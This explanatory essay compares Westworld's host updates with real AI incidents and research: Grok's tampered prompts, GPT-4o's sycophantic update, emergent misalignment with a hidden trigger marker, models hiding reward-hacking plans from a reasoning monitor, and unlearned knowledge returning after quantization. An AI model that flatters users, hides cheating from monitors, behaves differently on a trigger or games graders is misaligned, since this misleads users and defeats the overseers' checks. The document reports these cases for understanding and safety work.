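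Stringer used "understanding" to mean having a model of how the world works. A rat that has learned its way around a maze can take another route to the food when someone blocks the usual one. He contrasted this with a program that plays Atari games by learning which move to make for a given arrangement of pixels. He thought that AI would threaten people only if it began to understand the world, and that no system in 2016 did.

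Riedl, by contrast, described a danger from robots that understand only gains and losses of reward. He and Stringer may disagree less than they seem to. Riedl's robots plan ahead, so they need some idea of what their actions will do, and Stringer might have counted that as the beginning of understanding.

Conn also interviewed the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubted that anything as complex and brainlike as a host would be so easy to control. He thought the hosts were obviously conscious, but he called the bicameral mind, which Ford defends as a blueprint for machines, a hopeless theory even of robot consciousness. Chalmers thought it would be much easier to program robots to monitor their own thoughts.

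Stephan Bugaj, who designed robot personalities at Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia, focused on where the park stored its safety rules. In Inverse's *How Do We Get to 'Westworld?'*, published mid-season, he guessed that Ford and Bernard had given the hosts some rigid rules. A host could find and rewrite those rules if they were in the part of it that learns, but otherwise a person with access would have to set it free. The later episodes favor the second possibility, since Arnold changed Dolores and somebody using his name changed Maeve. The article treats the hosts' returning memories as a bug, as the park's staff did at that point in the season.

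In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that no existing system came close to the human ability to be reminded of one thing by another. The reveries would need this ability in order to find a suitable memory.

### Lessons for software teams

Game developers were among the first to recognize their own jobs in the park. By about a month after the pilot, io9 had interviewed several of them, including Walt Williams, a writer of *Spec Ops: The Line*, according to Game Developer.

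In *What Westworld Can Teach Us About Devops* (2017), the programmer David Copeland pays closer attention to the update. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software work closely with the people who keep it running. Copeland treats the hosts as servers owned by a careless company.

His first lesson is to install changes only on fresh, disposable machines. A company that updates its website this way builds a new server from a known recipe instead of patching one that has been running for years. It then sends visitors to the new server and throws the old one away, along with any forgotten files and settings. Westworld did the opposite and gave used hosts new characters.

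This might have been the most effective of Copeland's remedies, because it could have worked even if nobody noticed Ford's code. A reverie needs an old memory, and a new host has none. If the staff had built a new host to play the rancher, he could not have turned back into the Professor. But he would still have had ten years of memories from the ranch, so he might have warned Dolores anyway. To prevent that, Delos would have had to replace him after every loop, and hosts are much more expensive than rented servers.

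Copeland also wants a second person to review every change, so that whoever wrote it has to explain what it does and why the team needs it. In his account, the staff can't diagnose the hosts because only Bernard notices Ford's addition, and he can only guess who wrote it.

This is roughly true of Theresa, but not of the programmers. In the first episode, Bernard tells Elsie that the gestures are Ford's, and he does not seem to be guessing. In the second, Elsie blames them for Abernathy's breakdown. Gary Varner's review of the first episode also notes that the characters quickly blame Ford's update, although he thinks it wasn't the only cause. The programmers knew who wrote the code but not how it worked or what else it could reach. They could have learned both before the release if Ford had answered a reviewer honestly, so Copeland's advice is good even though he gets this part of the plot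 wrong.

Copeland's final lesson is about Ford, whom he considers a lone wolf with too much access. He suggests that no one should be able to use the most sensitive systems alone. A company that stores credit card numbers, for example, could split the access key between two employees. At Westworld, the other half of the key would probably have gone to Bernard, who could not refuse Ford.

Tom Wright, another programmer, wrote *9 things Westworld can teach us about software engineering* after watching the first season. Wright sets aside some of the twists and assumes that everyone wants the park to run well. This assumption favors the view that the update was an accident and makes Ford look arrogant rather than hostile.

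Wright calls Ford a "10x developer," a programmer who supposedly does the work of ten. He thinks such developers often write code that their colleagues can't follow. The colleagues stop reviewing it properly, the system becomes more complicated, and even fewer people understand it. He thinks bad workplaces create these developers more often than they hire them.

In Wright's account, Bernard, the head of Behavior, lets Ford skip code review out of deference to a senior colleague. Viewers never see Bernard approve the gestures before the release, but deference could explain why he didn't tell Theresa about them afterward. The show later reveals that Ford built Bernard and can give him orders, which could also explain his silence and is a problem that a healthier office culture would not have fixed.

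Wright's lesson about legacy code fits the plot better. Programmers inherit legacy code from people who may have left long ago. Wright argues that it hardly matters whether a former colleague meant harm, because the problem is that nobody knows what he left behind. Arnold's code probably gave Walter someone to talk to, and it let Dolores kill, but a reviewer who looked only at Ford's new gestures would have missed both.

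Wright also asks why the park had no regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. The park did have a standard interview, but he thinks its testing had become a ritual. Dolores's case supports him, since she gave all the right answers and then killed a fly. Repeating the interview with every host after every update would not have improved its questions.

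Some of the Behavior staff can edit the hosts' records of their conversations, so Wright advises engineers to check logs against other evidence. He also describes a bug he once investigated, in which the logs put events in an impossible order, and compares it to the way the series hides that some of its scenes take place decades apart. This comparison is weaker because the series hides the dates from its viewers but presumably not from the staff.

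Several of the other lessons would have helped only in part.

| Lesson | Author | Example from the park | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up between jobs | Wright | Old characters linger in the hosts | Yes, if the staff knew what was left |
| Set alerts for unsafe settings | Copeland | Felix raises Maeve's intelligence | Perhaps with Maeve, but not with Dolores |
| Keep a backup elsewhere | Copeland | The board smuggles out data | Yes, by making the smuggling unnecessary |
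| Collect diagnostics centrally | Wright | Elsie goes to an old theater for logs | Probably, since Bernard attacked her there |
| Get departments to cooperate | Both | Behavior and QA hide information | Only if Theresa gave up her own secret |

The backup might have helped more than it seems. Without the smuggling, Elsie would not have had to leave Walter's case to chase the woodcutter. Gestalt IT's somewhat lighthearted *The Storage Lessons from Westworld* reports that W. Curtis Preston, who writes about data storage, also found lessons about backups and insider threats in the series. Wright mentions that someone had already written a version for QA testers, but there seems to be little about it online.

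### Comparisons with language models

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the reveries with chatbots' memory features or with an update to a particular language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. There is therefore very little evidence that AI researchers use the reveries as a warning about model updates. Since 2022, writers have mostly borrowed other parts of the series, or just its vocabulary.

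In 2023, researchers at Google and Stanford used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a small virtual town. Each character started with a paragraph about its job, relationships and memories, then went about its day. According to Vice's *Google Tells AI Agents to Behave Like Believable Humans*, one popular commentator likened the experiment to an early version of Westworld. The comparison was to the park and its hosts, not to Ford's update.

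*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It names its memory system ReverieMem and opens with a quotation from Ford, but it credits cognitive psychology for the design and does not discuss the update. The paper tries to keep characters from using information they shouldn't have, which is almost the opposite of Ford's aim.

A language model that plays a character from a novel often uses facts the character couldn't know. Inspector Lestrade, for example, should not confirm something Sherlock Holmes worked out while Lestrade was elsewhere. ReverieMem gives each character first-person memories of its own scenes, and labels other stored facts with the names of the characters who could know them. It also stores examples of how each character behaves in different situations. Holmes can then be excited in one scene and composed in the next, which is similar to what Ford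 wanted from the reveries.

The researchers tested the system on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Some questions were about things the character could know, and the character was supposed to decline the rest. ReverieMem correctly declined 81.2% of the time. When the researchers kept the same facts in storage but removed the limits on who could use them, that rate fell to 49.8%. Accuracy on the questions the characters were supposed to answer also fell, from 68.1% to 55.0%.

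This is probably the closest thing to an experiment on the reveries, although Tang and colleagues do not present it as one. They changed the characters' behavior considerably by making existing facts accessible. ReverieMem also searches for memories that resemble the current question, which is a simple version of the reminding that Etzioni found missing in 2016. But its characters' memories come from novels, so they have no past of their own to resent.

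*Rehoboam by Accident* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, compares a real memory feature to Rehoboam, a computer in the third season of *Westworld* that predicts and steers people's lives. The feature lets Google's Gemini assistant use a person's email, photos and search history. A Google executive described how it recommended tires for his minivan based on photos of family road trips. Rehoboam is a better match than the reveries because Google's feature remembers things about its user, while the hosts remember what users did to them.

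ChatGPT's memory would be another obvious comparison, because OpenAI calls part of the system "dreaming" and Elsie says that dreams are mostly memories. OpenAI lets users read and correct a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them. Bernard had no such summary of the memories the reveries had brought back for Abernathy, and had to work them out from Abernathy's breakdown.

### Does the series distract from real risks?

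Some writers thought the hosts had little to teach us about real AI. Business Insider's *11 gripping questions raised by 'Westworld'* links the hosts' memories to Ford's update, then says that AI researchers consider out-of-control AI a myth. That claim was too sweeping even then. Riedl and Stringer both thought that existing systems posed no immediate danger, but neither called the danger a myth. The article itself adds that few experts had expected machines to learn to listen and speak as well as people, which they could already do to a limited degree.

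Stringer's predictions have also had mixed success. He told Nautilus that nobody would build anything like a host within a century, and he may be right. He also thought that trying to build a chatbot that could pass for a person was a dead end and that researchers should start with artificial mice and rats, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 grew out of programs that predict text.

In *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, Jeremy Hsu (2017) called the series escapist compared with the real concerns about AI, because its robots stay in a park and the visitors take a train home. Hsu wrote that real AI had already begun to change the communities it reached, much as the railroads had changed the West, and expected it to reshape people's livelihoods and whole economies.

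Hsu is right about the scale. Ford's update reached 200 machines at one resort, while a company that updates a popular chatbot can affect millions of people. It would take a survey of viewers to find out whether the series distracted anyone. Hsu also objects mainly to the idea of a robot uprising, and Copeland and Wright's lessons don't depend on one. An unreviewed change to a payroll program, for example, can leave thousands of people without their wages.

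## Have small changes to real AI systems had large, unexpected effects?

Small changes to real AI systems have had large effects that their developers did not foresee. In 2025, a few lines of text made one chatbot bring up the same political topic in unrelated conversations, and an extra source of feedback helped make another flatter its users. Neither change involved the system's own past. Giving models access to their past has had its clearest effect in a set of puzzle games, where it made them far more capable.

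### Grok's instructions, May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can question it publicly on the social network X. xAI writes its system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model processes before it answers. Editing this prompt is about the easiest way to change a chatbot, because it requires no training and takes effect at once.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee edited Grok's prompt without permission, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. The new text instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly told X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when their questions were unrelated, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

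The employee may have wanted to change only what Grok said about South Africa. But a chatbot processes its system prompt along with every question, so a badly worded instruction can affect answers on any subject.

The change to Grok's prompt was never properly tested. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had bypassed its existing, required review of prompt changes. Users noticed the strange replies because Grok was posting them in public. xAI reversed the edit, and Grok seemed normal by the next day.

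xAI promised further checks on its employees. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that anyone could comment on a change, according to its statement in IT-Online. It needed to do something, since it had also blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. A review that an employee can skip twice in about three months is not much of a safeguard.

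Like Ford, the employee slipped a change past colleagues who should have reviewed it, but the change did not give Grok access to its own past the way the reveries did for the hosts.

### Grok's retired code, July 2025

Publishing the prompts did not prevent a worse incident two months later. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI traced this to an update to the software that prepares material for Grok, and stressed that the language model itself was not involved. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "deprecated code," meaning old code marked for removal but still in place, had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

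In the formula r = f(s, m), the update left the model f unchanged but changed its inputs. Testing the language model alone would therefore have missed the fault. xAI needed to test the whole system with the kind of hostile posts Grok would receive on X.

The old code also brought back old instructions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI said an "unintended action" led to Grok receiving instructions such as not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A model given this instruction along with an extremist post may treat the post as an example of the tone it should take.

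The old code may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This change came only days before the posts and pushed Grok in the same direction. The company's explanation fits the timing better, since the faulty update was active for just 16 hours, but the new prompt could have made the fault worse. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the same posts through Grok with each change on its own.

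Anyone could have read the July 4 instruction because of the promise xAI made in May, but people who read an instruction still have to guess how it will affect a model's behavior.

The public again found the fault. xAI froze Grok's account on X that Tuesday evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI then removed the old code and reorganized the surrounding system. It apologized late Friday night, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

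Like the reveries, the Grok update let old material affect a system's behavior again, as when Abernathy's earlier character resurfaced. But Grok drew on posts written by other people, not on a record of its own experiences.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI's case is more instructive than either of xAI's because the company had tested its update and has explained in detail why the tests missed the problem. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

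The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its updates. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a score for each answer. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness.

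The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes can together have a large, unexpected effect even if neither does any harm alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

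- If users' ratings make up a quarter of the score, the candid answer wins by 0.725 to 0.6.
- If a second new signal favors flattery equally and takes another quarter, the main signal has only half the weight. The flattering answer now wins by 0.7 to 0.65.

An engineer who tried each change separately would see the candid answer win both times. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, which should have solved this problem, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

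The tests the company did have mostly gave good results. Its automated tests of behavior looked fine. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, whereas the new fault affected people who meant no harm. The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a particularly poor way to find this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to a model that flatters them. Testing with more users would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

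Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for. OpenAI had to weigh these vague complaints against good metrics. It trusted the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call."

OpenAI watched early use of the model for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users don't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, just by talking to it, so the old version came back as it had been before the update, whereas a host would have come back with a few more days of memories. OpenAI still could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

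The company had not announced this change properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even changes that seem minor. It also promised to test for sycophancy, and said that problems with a model's personality can block a release even when the metrics look good.

Like the reveries, this change was a subtle improvement that pleased the people who tried it first, but it did not depend on restored memories. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

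### Models trained on insecure code

Companies often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how far the effects of any one change can spread. Jan Betley and colleagues studied this with a controlled experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The researchers found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training.

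The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples of their own. Each example paired a request for coding help with an answer that contained a security hole. A typical hole might let an attacker read a private database. The answers did not warn the user about the hole, and none of the examples discussed ethics, politics or the future of AI.

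The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. In some, the model wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved overall, because the researchers had selected those eight questions. On a wider set of questions that they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is still a lot for a model fine-tuned only to write bad code. The *Nature* version reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

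The team needed to know which part of the training was responsible, so it trained other models for comparison.

| Training | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests, secure code | Whether any coding practice has this effect | Almost no misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, to teach a security class | Whether the code alone is to blame | Almost no misalignment |
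| Compliance with harmful requests | Whether the model had simply lost its restraint | More compliance, much less misalignment |
| Insecure code only after a certain marker | Whether the effect can stay hidden | Misalignment mainly when the marker appeared |

The second comparison is the most informative. The code had the same flaws, but the user had a good reason to want them. The model therefore seems to have learned something from how the answers deceived the user, rather than from the flaws themselves.

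The third shows why an ordinary safety test could miss the problem. Testers often ask a model for something harmful and check that it refuses. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its summary of the research that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. The model with the hidden marker would be even harder to catch, because testers who didn't know the marker would probably find nothing wrong. Some viewers think the hosts work in a similar way, with a particular phrase triggering behavior that otherwise stays hidden.

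### Why would bad code change anything else?

The best explanation so far is that training on the code changes the character the model plays. A language model learns from huge amounts of text by all sorts of people, including villains, so it can write as many different characters. Companies train it to play a helpful assistant. If it is then trained on answers that quietly sabotage the user, the simplest way to make those answers more likely may be to make its character less helpful in general.

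A simplified calculation shows how quickly a few examples could have this effect. Suppose the author of the answers has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being helpful. A malicious author leaves a security hole in 90% of answers, and a helpful one does so by mistake in 10%. Each answer with a hole multiplies the odds of malice by nine:

odds after n flawed answers = (1/99) × 9ⁿ

After three flawed answers, the odds are 729 to 99, or about an 88% chance of malice. But if the user asked for the flaws, both authors would include them. The odds would then stay at 1 to 99 however many examples there were, which matches what happened with the security class. The model does not literally do this calculation, but training could push it in the same direction. It still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

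Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity in misaligned models that was also strong when a model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made an aligned model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model less so. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also reversed most of the misalignment.

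Later work suggests that the necessary change inside a model can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* summarizes experiments in which researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations about extreme sports. They found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and could produce it with a single rank-1 adapter, about the simplest addition one can make to a model.

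A model multiplies its internal signals by large tables of numbers. If x is the incoming signal and W is one such table, the output is Wx. A rank-1 adapter leaves W alone and adds a correction:

y = Wx + b(a · x)

Here a and b are lists of numbers. The adapter measures how far x points in the direction a, then adds that much of b. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, but training the adapter sets only 8,000. An engineer who judged the change by its size would probably not expect it to alter a model's answers about power or society.

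*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The shifts were fairly similar for the training examples and unrelated test questions, so learning the narrow task seems to have moved the models' responses to both in much the same direction. The researchers could also use a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that some of the weaknesses were already there, although the prediction does not show what caused them.

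It may be possible to teach a model the bad habit without the wider effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes research by Soligo and colleagues that adds a training penalty to discourage the model from changing its answers to questions outside the narrow task. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

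Ordinary training does not seem to lead easily to this narrower solution. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned its task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a strong example, though they may have missed one because they tried only a single task. If the broad change is easier to learn, a company could cause it without doing anything unusual.

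In both the experiment and Abernathy's breakdown, a narrow change brought out a wider character already present in the system. But GPT-4o had never worked as that character, and it had no memory of mistreatment to give it a grievance.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A change in training can also make bad behavior harder to see. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a difficult bug might write that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug.

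*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a training penalty that backfired. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning, and they penalized the first model for writing that it planned to cheat. It learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but kept cheating.

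Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one point for passing a task, that an honest attempt passes half the time, and that a shortcut always passes. An honest attempt then averages 0.5 points. A penalty of 0.8 for every shortcut would reduce the shortcut's score to 0.2, so honest attempts would score higher on average. If the penalty applies only when the model mentions the shortcut, an unmentioned shortcut still gets the full point, so training favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

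Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Baker and colleagues also checked what the model did, so they could see that it wasn't. They advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

Like the reveries, the penalty had an effect well beyond its stated purpose, but it hid information about the model instead of bringing hidden information back. It is more like the park's safety interview, which rewards a host for giving the right answers.

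### What memory did for puzzle scores

All these cases involved a change in propensity. Before the April update, GPT-4o could have written a flattering letter if asked, and the update made it flatter people who hadn't asked. Showing a gain in capability requires a task at which the earlier system fails even when it tries to succeed.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional computer games that come with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics.

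The cause was largely the software that connected the model to the games. After every move, this software threw away the model's private reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each time. When the history grew too long, the model also lost access to its oldest moves.

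OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The company estimated that an average human tester would score 48%. In one game where no leading model had got beyond the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested. But The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the test, agreed that such settings were fair if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies would be harder, but accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

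ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, now reports two scores. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it can also keep its hidden reasoning between moves and use its maker's method of summarizing long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and for a Google model.

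| Model | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, best scores | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gained almost 30 points without any change to the model itself. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that thinking harder about each move doesn't make up for a poor memory. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup at the highest level of reasoning effort, but 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest level, and the whole test cost slightly less with the adapter.

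This makes progress between models easy to misread. In the ARC Prize results table, OpenAI's score rises about 92 points in eight weeks, from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so roughly 55 of those points came with the new model and 37 with the adapter. This split is approximate because an older model might have gained more or less from the adapter.

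These were latent abilities. A company could miss a dangerous ability by testing a model on a basic setup, then sell the model with its memory switched on.

This is the closest real match to how the reveries work, since access to earlier experience changed what the same system could do. But the engineers wanted the improvement, the reasoning came from the current game rather than a past life, and nothing in the scores suggests that the model acquired new aims.

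A model can also gain capability while its propensities get worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the model's ability to solve extremely hard problems but finds it bad at working out what its user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user would. This is one reviewer's opinion, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative too. A customer could not have predicted these problems from the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

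## Can erased information return in a real AI system?

Engineers can remove information from an AI system, test that it is gone, and still see it come back. How easily it returns depends on where the system stored it. *Westworld* obscures this by treating a host's memory as a single store. Abernathy's old character, his recollections of the ranch and his conversation with Ford all seem to be in the same place, and one update makes them all accessible. A real language model stores these kinds of information separately, and each has to be erased in a different way.

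### Where a model keeps information

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, describes three places where an AI system can hold information. The first is the model's weights, which are set during training. The second is an external memory, a store of records outside the model that software can search. The third is the context window, which holds the text the model is processing, including the current conversation.

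Suppose you tell a chatbot that your dog Rex is afraid of thunder. For the rest of that chat, it can use this fact because your message is still in the context window. If it mentions Rex in a new chat next week, it is probably using a stored record of what you said. The general fact that thunder frightens many dogs was already in its weights before you said anything. In the formula r = f(s, m), the weights are f, the current conversation is s and the stored records are m.

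Developers normally train a language model and then freeze its weights, so a chatbot usually doesn't learn from each conversation as a person would. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, called the belief that it does one of the most common misconceptions about language models.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a model that edits its own weights. According to a commentary by Stephen Downes (2026), the researchers tested it by giving it a broken version to repair, and it had to work out which of 27 billion numbers to change. If companies adopt this method, a chatbot could keep its experiences in its weights. For now, what it remembers about a user is normally stored in records.

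The context window is the easiest of these to clear, since each new chat starts with a new one. Someone can also delete records if they find every copy. A fact in the weights is much harder to remove because it has no entry of its own, and the numbers that encode it are also used for other things.

### Making a model forget

A company may want to remove something from a model's weights because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The surest way is to retrain the model without the material, but this is slow and very expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the material.

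Training normally changes the weights to make the training text more likely. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes them to make the text the model should forget less likely. On its own, this can wreck the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried it on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The models scored zero on questions about both the material they were supposed to forget and the material they were supposed to keep.

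Researchers therefore usually give the model two goals at once:

total penalty = penalty for remembering the unwanted text + α × penalty for getting worse at the rest

The number α sets how much the second goal matters. Researchers meet that goal by making very small changes to the weights. These protect the model's other abilities, but they may leave most of the unwanted knowledge in place and only stop it from showing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports a similar argument that safety training often seems to act as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

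### How rounding brought back forgotten text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this hidden knowledge could return without anyone looking for it. They took models that had been through unlearning and quantized them, which means rounding the weights so that each takes up less space. People routinely do this to run large models on cheaper computers and expect it to make a model slightly worse.

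With the unlearning methods that try to protect the rest of the model, full-precision models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That average rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

The table shows the results for one of these methods on the Harry Potter novels. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

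| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the novels, then unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model reproduced the novels no better than a model trained without them, so a tester would probably have approved it. After its weights were rounded to 4 bits, it could reproduce much of the text again. The model trained without the novels did not improve after rounding, so rounding must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the unlearned model.

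The 83% figure somewhat overstates the recovery. For the method in the table, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to about 89%. The 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, which compares the unlearned model with an original that rounding had also made worse. Against the full-precision original, the figure is 76%. Applying this stricter comparison to all the methods in the average lowers the 83% to roughly 60%, which is still nearly three times as much as the models seemed to know before rounding.

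Rounding has this effect because it can cancel small changes. With N bits, the allowed values are a fixed step apart:

step = largest weight / 2ᴺ⁻¹

In the researchers' example, the largest weight is 200, so the quantization step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 40 to 43.

- At 4 bits, both 40 and 43 round to 50, so the change disappears.
- At 8 bits, 40 rounds to about 40.6 and 43 to about 43.8, so the change survives.

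If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original, which still contains information from the novels.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. With the method in the table, the score then stayed at about 16 after 4-bit rounding. But with another method, the model's score on a general trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero. Bernard refuses to remove Maeve's memories of her daughter for a similar reason, telling her he can't do it without destroying her.

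This is the real case closest to how the reveries reached memories that the staff had wiped. An ordinary technical change, made for another purpose, restored access to information that a test had shown to be gone. However, the models recovered passages from books, and nothing in the study suggests that they recovered experiences or acquired new aims.

### Leaving the material out

A model can't recover what it never learned, so some researchers remove unwanted material before training. Similarly, David Copeland advised the park to give a role to a new host instead of wiping an old one.

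In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

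The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked the material after further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

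The filter kept the material out of the weights, but the filtered models could still use it when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer to a question. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developers left out. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

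O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false documents about the topic, hoping that a model taught falsehoods would be harder to correct than one taught nothing about it. They found no convincing benefit, and the documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by teaching them enough about the subject to guess well. The park uses a similar method when it gives each host an invented past.

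Two studies from 2026 look for better ways to keep knowledge out of a model, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an earlier model, learned some basic French, for example, from English documents that contained a few French phrases.

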